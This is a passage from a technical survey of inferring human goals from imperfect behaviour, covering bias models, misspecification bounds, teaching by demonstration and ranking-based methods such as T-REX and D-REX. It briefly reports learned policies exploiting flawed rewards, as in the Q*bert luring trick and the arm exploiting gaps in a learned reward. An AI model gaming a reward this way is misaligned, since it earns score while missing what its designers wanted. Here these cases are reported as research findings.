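They also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It used this finding to work out where each player expected a thruster to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often, and their agreement with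 the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that the learned beliefs were useful, but it doesn't test whether the method recovers people's rewards, which Reddy and colleagues examined only in simulation. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, so some of the improvement may have come from slowing the game down.

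### Things people fail to notice

Drivers can't attend to everything on the road. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) models a driver who picks a few objects to attend to and drives as if nothing else existed. If the true state is $s$ and the driver attends to the set of objects $C$, the driver follows the optimal policy for the simplified state $s[C]$.

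The driver's choice of $C$, the set of objects to attend to, is partly sensible. A set scores well if planning with it leads to good driving, but it loses a point for each object it contains, so a driver will usually ignore a parked car that isn't in the way. The model then adds a bias for or against noticing each kind of object. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California might tend to overlook ice. The probability of attending to $C$ grows exponentially with the sum of its score and these biases.

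An observer never sees which objects a driver had in mind, so Banerjee and colleagues add up the probability of the observed driving over every possible $C$ and choose the bias that makes the total largest.

They also tried to explain biased driving with standard IRL, in a small grid with ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars. The simulated driver tended to ignore ice. The IRL method could give ice its own reward and adjust the amount of random error and the discount rate, but its best imitation was erratic and sometimes never reached the goal. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the imitation crossed one and mostly avoided the other. No setting of those rewards reproduced the behaviour of a driver who didn't know that the ice was there.

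With 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered biases about cones and ice well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. Hitting a parked car is so bad that even a driver inclined to overlook parked cars usually watches for them. Dangerous habits of inattention may therefore rarely show in ordinary driving.

For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, while a trained AI driver that attended to one vehicle at a time controlled the car under study. The method reliably recovered three attentional biases from 80 drives, or about 12 minutes of driving, by each of 215 simulated drivers. They did not apply it to the human drivers in the recordings, and they assumed that the reward was known. The experiment therefore shows how to estimate a bias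 when the goal is known, which is the first half of Reddy and colleagues' approach, but inferring an unknown goal from inattentive driving is still to be done.

### What a wrong model costs

To compare biases, it helps to put them in one framework. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state to someone who acts optimally:

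$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

For each action $a$, the sum runs over the states $s'$ that $a$ might lead to. Each term adds the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of $s'$ and multiplies the result by the probability of reaching $s'$. The person takes the action with the highest total. Each bias changes one part of the equation.

| Part | Bias | Change |
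|---|---|---|
| $\max$ | Random error | Use a Boltzmann-weighted average instead of the maximum |
| $P$ | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power $n$ and rescale |
| $P$ | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by $e^{\omega \times \text{value of the outcome}}$ and rescale |
| $r$ | Loss aversion | Count a gain as $\log(1+r)$ and a loss as $-c\log(1+\lvert r\rvert)$ |
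| $+$ | Caring mostly about peaks | Use the larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r + \alpha V(s')$ |
| $\gamma$ | Short-sightedness | Lower $\gamma$, or look only $h$ steps ahead |
| $\gamma$ | Hyperbolic discounting | Divide $r + V(s')$ by $1 + kV(s')$ |

For example, if an action succeeds 80% of the time, someone with an illusion of control of strength $n = 2$ acts as if it succeeds 94% of the time, since $0.8^2 / (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.94$.

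Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. There were 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs using Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the log loss, $-\log P(\text{true reward} \mid \text{behaviour})$, averaged over many trials, so a lower score was better.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. A learner that ignores the behaviour and gives all 64 rewards equal probability scores $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$. One that gives the true reward a probability of 50% scores 0.69, but one that gives it 0.1% scores 6.9, which is worse than ignoring the behaviour. If the train clerk wants to save money, an observer who ignores the ten bookings scores 0.69, one who knows about the habit scores 0.62, and one who uses the plain Boltzmann model scores 10.

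In the simulations, too, a learner that treated a systematic bias as Boltzmann noise could do worse than one that made no inference at all. In a separate grid, for instance, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to enter their plans. A Boltzmann learner assumes that they considered both, and infers that the larger reward can't be much better. The learner used $\beta = 10$. A lower value would probably have limited the damage, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ is more dangerous than underestimating it.

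Systematic biases, like random error, can also make a demonstrator more informative. When the learner knew the bias exactly, many biased demonstrators revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational ones did. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which this was true.

In a driving simulation, a car could merge between two others, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four, so the learner gained almost no information. Its log loss was 1.383, compared with $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ for a uniform guess. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged, unless they cared a great deal about speed, in which case they tried to overtake by leaving the road. This difference in behaviour reduced the learner's log loss to 0.690.

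This benefit requires a bias that makes people with different goals behave differently. The clerk's habit instead produces the same direct ticket under either goal, so even an observer who models the habit perfectly learns less from each booking than they would from a clerk without it.

Nobody will know a real person's bias exactly, but a rough model can still help. Chan and colleagues found that, in many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong type of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. The same is true of the clerk's bookings. If the habit accounts for 60% of bookings but the observer assumes 40%, the odds for "time" come out at 4 to 1 instead of 0.86 to 1, which is a small error compared with 22,000 to 1.

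### How accurate the model must be

These simulations suggest that a better behaviour model gives a better estimate of the goal. Two theoretical papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether this can be guaranteed.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in a behaviour model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real policy. This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its probability in the model, averaged over the actions the person really takes. It is zero for a perfect model. For the clerk with the habit who wants to save money, the plain Boltzmann model has a divergence of about 0.91.

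Hong and colleagues' first result is a worst case. If actions can vary continuously, then for any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. They construct this person by adding an extreme preference for a tiny range of actions around each one in the data. The ranges are so narrow that they hardly affect the divergence between the person's policy and the model, but every demonstration falls inside one. A real person is unlikely to have biases that match the recorded data so precisely.

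Their second result is a guarantee. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward function, $\tilde\theta$ the learner's estimate, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model. Then, under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. This guarantee holds only if a single reward function fits the data best and the model is strongly log-concave. Strong log-concavity means that as the reward parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability forms a single hill with a curvature of at least $c$. So if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action likely again. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple 3-by-3 grid can violate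 this condition. In their example, "up" can be the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but a poor one when it is between 4 and 6.

They then bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the model by $\tilde\gamma$, it is at most

$$\frac{2\,\lvert A\rvert\, R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;\lvert\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*\rvert,$$

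where $\lvert A\rvert$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. This is proportional to the error, but the slope can be steep. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 133, far too large to reassure anyone.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than these numbers. In grids and in Lunar Lander, small errors in the learner's model of the human led to small errors in the inferred reward. This also held for a policy cloned from the play of ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. As the learner's model was moved towards this human policy, the reward estimate improved steadily. But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so two very different goals were unlikely to produce similar behaviour.

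Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank policies: 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. For the standard behaviour models, they prove that with any error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5.

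They illustrate the second case with a slippery floor. Suppose that someone who tries to step right on a tiled floor lands straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and that the other directions work the same way. The following numbers fit the example:

| Where the person lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | +1 | −1 |
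| Diagonally right | +1 | +2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | +1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to step right earns 1 on average under either reward, so people with rewards A and B behave identically. On a dry floor, they want opposite things. A learner that wrongly assumes the floor is dry may infer reward A when it sees someone with reward B heading right.

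As in the example of the delayed trains, a smaller mismatch causes a reversal only if the rewards are larger. If steps go astray 1% of the time, reward B must assign 199 to landing diagonally right and −199 to landing diagonally left.

The two papers are compatible because they give different guarantees for different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every reward function, so one strange counterexample defeats it. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, which excludes pairs like A and B. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that nobody has shown strong log-concavity to be typical.

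The papers also measure error differently. Suppose the true reward for turning left is 0.01 and the learner estimates −0.01. The squared error is tiny, so the guarantee from Hong and colleagues can hold, yet the learner has the preference backwards. Conversely, a learner that multiplies every reward by 100 has a large squared error but still ranks every policy correctly.

In practice, the harm done by errors about a habit depends on how far a designer can narrow down the possible goals beforehand. With two candidate goals for the clerk, moderate errors do moderate harm. The odds for "time" are 1.7 to 1 if the habit accounts for half of the bookings and 0.49 to 1 if it accounts for 70%. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the remaining rewards include the true one. A clerk who books direct trains because changing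 trains is difficult with a wheelchair has neither of the observer's two candidate goals, and a more accurate model of the habit would not reveal that.

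## Reading behaviour as a signal of the goal

A cook preparing a chicken for dinner works quickly and keeps the raw meat away from other food. If a novice is watching, the same cook may make a show of washing their hands to teach the novice that it matters. This demonstration is slower, but it is better evidence of what the cook cares about.

Boltzmann rationality and hand-built models of bias both treat an action as an attempt, however clumsy, to achieve a goal. But an action can indicate a goal without being a good attempt to achieve it, or an attempt at all. An observer can interpret such actions by working out how a teacher would choose them, or by studying records of people whose goals are already known.

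### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), modelled teaching by demonstration in three steps:

1. A person who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann model, which gives each demonstration $j$ a probability under each reward function $R$.
2. An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to work out $P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)$, the probability of each reward function given the demonstration.
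3. A teacher anticipates the observer's conclusion and chooses demonstrations with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. Someone drawing even numbers at random is as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. A teacher should prefer the second set, because a learner might take the first to mean "the number 2".

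In the first of two online experiments, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. People in the "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. In the "showing" group, the bonus depended on the later performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal. Two of the goals could be reached by a route that made the destination clearer early on. The showing group took that route in an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the doing group. The showing group also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

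The second experiment, with 58 people, used tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were showing the task, rather than only doing it, took roundabout routes over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe colours. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from the people who were showing, even though it assumed that everyone was only doing the task. These teachers knew the exact reward and had a financial incentive to teach well. The experiments therefore show that people can adapt their behaviour to an observer, but they don't measure how often people do so unprompted.

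*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes instrumental goals, which concern the state of the world, from belief-directed goals, which concern what an observer thinks. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes has both kinds of goal, because he wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn how to tie them.

### Why a poor performance can be the best demonstration

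*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning from a person as a game between the person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The person therefore has a reason to teach, and may accept less reward now so that the robot can earn more later.

In their example, each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$. The robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It watches the person make two items in any combination, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes the person is simply making the most valuable items.

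| The person makes | Worth | The robot's average estimate of $\theta$ | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples scores slightly higher as a performance, but it leads the robot to infer that the person cares much more about staples than they do. By choosing a different demonstration, the person gives up 0.02 in reward and gains 4.1.

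Making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when $\theta$ is between $41/92$ (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, $51/92$ (about 0.554). A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with two valuable areas. In an ordinary demonstration, the person went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In an instructive demonstration, the person visited both areas. Across 500 random reward functions, a robot running maximum-entropy IRL performed better after instructive demonstrations. These worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of random error, since a robot learns little from behaviour it assumes is either random or perfect.

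Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games take a lot of computation to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced that computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. This let them solve larger games, in which the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward by interpreting the person's behaviour as teaching.

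### Mistaking a worker for a teacher

A robot that assumes it is being taught draws stronger conclusions from each action. If the observer of the train clerk assumed a teacher with $\alpha = 2$, each direct ticket would be $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely under "time" as under "money", instead of 7.4. After the ten bookings, the odds for "time" would be 485 million to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. That extra confidence is unjustified if the clerk was just buying tickets.

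Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or the reverse. In their illustration, a robot watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. When the grass is open, someone who is just walking uses it half the time, but a teacher always uses it to show that it is allowed. When the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

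To put numbers on this, suppose that the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits, and that crossing it gains the robot 3 if it is open and costs 1 if it isn't. The robot sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes they are just walking, it gives the grass a one-in-three chance of being open, so crossing is worth $\frac{1}{3} \times 3 - \frac{2}{3} \times 1 = \frac{1}{3}$ and it crosses. If it assumes they are teaching, it is certain that the grass is off limits. The average payoffs are:

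| | The person is just walking | The person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| The robot assumes walking | 1 | 1 |
| The robot assumes teaching | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Assuming teaching pays off when it is true, but it produces the lowest figure in the table when it is false.

Milli and Dragan prove that in every game in which the person and robot share a payoff, treating a teacher as a non-teacher is never worse than treating a non-teacher as a teacher. The proof chains three comparisons. With a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it responds optimally to teaching. With a robot that doesn't expect teaching, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher, who ignores the robot, since otherwise the person would have no reason to teach. With a non-teacher, a robot that doesn't expect teaching does at least as well as one that does.

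Milli and Dragan then tried both robots on the data from the coloured-tile experiment. The robot that didn't expect teaching was at least as accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although in that case the difference was not statistically significant. The robot that expected teaching did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its advantage disappeared with real people because they departed from the model. Only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell only to about 90%, which would still have left it ahead. People must also have departed from the model in ways that they did not identify.

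A model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring goals. The proof, restated here with train tickets, uses nine clerks who book one ticket each. Of the three who want to save time, two book direct trains and one books a journey with a change. Of the six who want to save money, two book journeys with a change and four book late-night bargains. One behaviour model matches these shares exactly. Another swaps the money-savers' shares, so that two-thirds of their bookings are journeys with a change and one-third are late-night bargains. The observed bookings are four times as probable under the accurate model. But an observer who starts with even odds on the two goals for each clerk gives the correct goals for all nine clerks a joint probability of 0.125 with the accurate model and 0.148 with the other.

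The accurate model does worse here only because the observer's starting odds don't reflect that there are twice as many money-savers. The second model's error happens to compensate for this. With the right starting odds, the accurate model does better. The warning applies more to models that are only partly right, which can predict what most people do and still be wrong about the small differences between people with different goals.

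### Records of people with known goals

The observer could collect bookings by clerks whose goals are known, rather than model the clerk's mind. If those clerks take the direct train at the top of the page out of habit on 60% of bookings, direct trains will make up about 87% of the recorded bookings for "time" and 64% of those for "money". One direct ticket then raises the chance that the goal is "time" only from 50% to 58%, while one late-night bargain lowers it to 12%. Multiplying the ratios for the clerk's ten bookings gives odds of 0.86 to 1, the same as if the observer had modelled the habit by hand. Using recorded bookings therefore corrects for the order in which the site lists trains, even if nobody has noticed that order.

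They also require a lot of data. With 100 recorded bookings for each goal, chance alone would typically make the final odds wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. With 10,000, the typical error would be about 11%.

Counting works for three kinds of ticket but not for routes or arm movements, which rarely repeat exactly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to stand in for the planner, which turns a person's goal into behaviour. Their main method works in two stages:

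1. Show the network tasks with known rewards, and adjust its parameters until it predicts what the demonstrator did.
2. Freeze the parameters. For a new task, adjust the reward until the network's output matches the observed behaviour.

Known rewards provide information that behaviour alone cannot. The method also assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

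They tested the method on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids, using 7,000 policies with known rewards to train the planner and 1,000 to test it. The demonstrators included hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, each with and without random error. They scored the method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn if it followed the inferred reward function.

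| How the system interprets behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Assumes optimality | 67.0% |
| Learns the planner and rewards together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The version in the last row predicted the demonstrators' actions in new grids more accurately than any other version, but it learned almost nothing useful about their goals. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions correctly, compared with 62% for the version in the first row.

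All these systems used the same neural network as an approximate planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The exact planner also beat the learned one on every biased demonstrator who made no random errors, even though it was wrong about their biases. It did poorly on some noisy demonstrators, scoring 8.7% on two kinds. Shah and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the gain from learning people's biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan.

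### Going straight from behaviour to reward

Schwarzer and colleagues later removed the planner. Their method, Supervised Reward Inference, trains a network to take in behaviour and output rewards. For each training task, it needs some behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network, $f$, condenses $N$ recorded behaviours $T_1, \dots, T_N$ into a description of the task. Another part, $g$, uses that description to predict the reward of any state $S$. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average squared error,

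$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(S,\, f(T_1, \dots, T_N)) - R(S)\big)^2\Big].$$

The labelled states need not appear in the recorded behaviour. This matters because a robot acting on the inferred reward may enter states that no demonstrator visited.

When several reward functions fit the behaviour, the prediction that minimises squared error for a state is its average reward across them, weighted by their probabilities. In the ticket example, odds of 0.86 to 1 mean a 46% chance of "time", so the network should predict a reward of $0.46 \times 2 = 0.92$ for a direct ticket, 1 for a journey with one change, and $0.54 \times 2 = 1.08$ for a late-night bargain. It would recommend the bargain by a small margin.

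Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the number of training tasks grows without limit, the network's predictions converge to these averages. A policy that is optimal for the predicted rewards then earns as much on average as any policy could, given the observed behaviour. This follows because a policy's total reward is a sum of individual rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The theorem requires a network that can represent the right answer, training that finds the best fit, labels that cover all the relevant states, and new behaviour from the same distribution as the training data. It doesn't guarantee that the network will identify the right goal, because if two goals always produce the same behaviour, even the best possible learner can only weigh them by how common each was in the training data.

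The main experiments used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task the arm must reach a point, and in the other it must pick up an object and place it somewhere. The demonstrators were programs, many of them deliberately bad. The network normally learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 10,000 labelled states. A separate policy then trained on the inferred reward. Its score was its average closeness to the goal, where 0 means no nearer than at the start and 1 means at the goal.

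In the pick-and-place task, some demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the destination without touching the object. A policy trained on the reward inferred from these gestures scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods scored no better than 0, which is unsurprising because copying a gesture doesn't move the object.

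Errors that followed a fixed rule were easier to handle than heavy random error. In one test, the arm reliably reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the goal. The method still inferred a reward from a single demonstration that led to nearly optimal behaviour, because it had learned from the training tasks how the wrong place related to the right one. So a systematic error, which never cancels in an average, may be fully reversible when there are known goals to compare it against. The clerk's habit is not reversible, because it leads to the same direct ticket under either goal.

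Labels were the main constraint. When the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, a learner trained on 1,280 tasks scored 0.78 on pick-and-place, but one trained on 80 tasks with 100 labels each scored 0.02. The network sometimes gave high rewards to useless behaviour where the labelled states left gaps, and the policy learned to exploit these mistakes. Predicting the goal's position directly avoided this problem and scored 0.76 with only 80 tasks, but the designer must already know that the goal can be written as a position.

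On the grids from Shah and colleagues, a version of Supervised Reward Inference scored close to the maximum and matched or beat the learned planner for every type of demonstrator. This undercuts the pessimism of 2019, since much of the loss seems to have come from that particular neural planner rather than from learning about biases in itself.

### When the people or the setting change

Suppose the booking site starts listing late-night bargains first, and clerks take them by habit on 60% of bookings. A clerk who wants to save time might then book six bargains, one journey with a change and three direct trains. Someone who knew about the new habit would calculate odds of 63 to 1 for "time". Someone using the old records would instead calculate odds of about 64,000 to 1 for "money", because bargains used to be a strong sign of wanting to save money.

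The same problem can arise if the records come from different people. With records of clerks who always read the whole list, the observer would again arrive at the Boltzmann model's odds of 22,000 to 1 for "time". A network that maps behaviour straight to reward also learns how common each goal was in training. If four-fifths of the recorded clerks were saving time, the network's odds for "time" would be 3.4 to 1, compared with 0.86 to 1 if both goals were equally common.

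Schwarzer and colleagues drew their training and test behaviour from the same distribution, so their results don't measure this kind of damage. Recording the page layout and collecting bookings under several layouts would help with the first problem, but someone must first suspect that layout matters. Someone still has to judge whether the new setting resembles the old one, even if the bias doesn't need to be named.

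### Where the goal labels come from

In a simulation, the designer writes the reward function and can label as many states as needed. With people, an experimenter can assign goals, but this may change the behaviour. Suppose the clerk's manager offers a bonus for fast journeys one week and for cheap ones the next. The clerk may scroll more to earn it, so that the habit accounts for only 20% of bookings. Based on records from those two weeks, the original ten bookings would give odds of about 51 to 1 for "time", but the figure for an ordinary week is 0.86 to 1.

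Asking clerks what they wanted doesn't change their ordinary behaviour, but the labels are only as accurate as the answers. If one clerk in ten named the wrong goal at random, the odds would move from 0.86:1 to about 1.06:1, which is a tolerable error. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If clerks who want to save time often claim to be saving money because that sounds responsible, the network will learn to predict the claim, and testing it against more claims would not reveal the problem.

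Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how well their method would work with rewards estimated from people's preferences, facial expressions or occasional ratings. Each signal requires its own assumption about how it relates to what the person wants. That assumption may be easier to check for a rating of one finished journey than for months of bookings, and in that case the ratings are worth collecting.

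## Learning from rankings and from limits on error

A clerk who books the first train on the list out of habit may still be able to tell which of two weeks of bookings was better. The clerk's manager may know roughly how much the clerk's mistakes cost. An observer can use either kind of knowledge without modelling how the clerk makes mistakes, and may learn a policy better than any in the records.

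### Ranking finished work

Suppose the clerk's ten tickets in one week are the usual six direct trains, three journeys with one change and one late-night bargain. In another week, the clerk books three direct trains, four journeys with one change and three bargains. The usual week is worth 15 if the goal is to save time and 5 if it is to save money, while the other week is worth 10 either way. If the clerk says the other week went better, the goal is probably to save money, even though the two weeks together contain nine direct trains and only four bargains.

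Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that turns such judgements into a reward function. A neural network gives each state a reward, and the score of a demonstration, $S(\tau)$, is the total over its states. If someone has ranked $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$, the model gives that ranking the probability

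$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{S(\tau_j)}}{e^{S(\tau_i)} + e^{S(\tau_j)}},$$

and training minimises the sum of $-\log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j)$ over the ranked pairs.

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and $\beta = 1$, applied to the judgement instead of the performance. It assumes that people can usually recognise the better of two demonstrations, but neither has to be good. The clerk's verdict has a probability of 99.3% if the goal is money and 0.7% if it is time, so this one comparison gives odds of 148 to 1 for "money".

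Ordinary IRL fits a reward function that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so the policy it produces tends to stay close to them. T-REX fits one that accounts for why some demonstrations are better than others, and relies on that trend continuing. If weeks with more bargains rank higher, the best policy under the learned reward books ten bargains. For a clerk who wants to save money, ten bargains are worth 20, twice as much as the better week.

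Brown and colleagues ran their main test on Atari games, using twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained reinforcement-learning agents. They ranked the demonstrations by true score, but the network saw only the screen, with the score hidden. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut them into 6,000 pairs of short clips and gave each clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor demonstration can contain a good stretch, but the clips gave the network far more training data.

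| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. But a high score didn't always mean it had learned the goal. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the policy got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

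With recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX clearly beat the best human in three of five games. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the artificial players. They took the most common of six answers for each pair, which was right only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated having about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

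The hopping-robot test introduced errors by randomly swapping adjacent demonstrations in the ranking, so most of the errors mixed up demonstrations of similar quality. A bias shared by all the rankers would do more damage. If they all prefer flashy play to safe play, the majority vote keeps that preference and the network learns it.

Researchers still use the T-REX loss. *TROFI* (2025) applies it to recorded data, only part of which is ranked, and uses the learned reward to label the rest. *SPLASH!* (2025) points to a weakness on long tasks, where different sections are hard to compare.

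### Making a ranking out of noise

Ranking takes effort, and old recordings may come without anyone who can rank them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proposed a method called D-REX that produces the ranking automatically:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations.
2. Run the copy, but replace each action with a random one with probability $\eta$. Repeat this for several values of $\eta$.
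3. Rank every run with less noise above every run with more.
4. Train a reward function on this ranking with T-REX, and find a good policy for it.

The idea is that outcomes that become rarer as noise increases are probably ones the demonstrator was trying to achieve. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. In Enduro, for example, it scored 248, against 134 for the best demonstration. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14.

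Brown and colleagues also proved a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The demonstrator's shortfall from the best possible total must exceed

$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap between the feature totals of the learned policy and the best one, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward of any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is 200 times that error. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, but only if the learned reward is accurate.

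In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. If three runs have total rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least noisy to most, and $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when $r_2$ is exactly halfway between them. If the other two runs had 0% and 100% noise, the middle run would therefore get the same reward whether it had 1% noise or 50%.

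Chen and colleagues measured how performance really falls in ten simulated environments. An S-shaped curve,

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0,$$

fitted almost perfectly, although its four parameters differed between tasks. Their method, SSRR, first uses an existing IRL algorithm to get a rough reward function and policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to those scores. It then trains a new reward function whose total for each run matches the curve, which smooths out errors in the rough one.

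On three simulated robots, the final rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.94 to 0.97, compared with −0.02 to 0.85 for D-REX. Policies trained on the final rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times as much as the average demonstration. The researchers also taught a real robot arm a topspin table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster on average than the demonstrations did.

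### When noise makes the demonstrator better

D-REX and SSRR both depend on noise making behaviour worse. Brown and colleagues analysed this for a copy that picks the best of $|A|$ actions with the same probability $q$ in every state. The chance of a mistake at noise level $\eta$ then simplifies to

$$(1 - q) + \eta\left(q - \frac{1}{|A|}\right).$$

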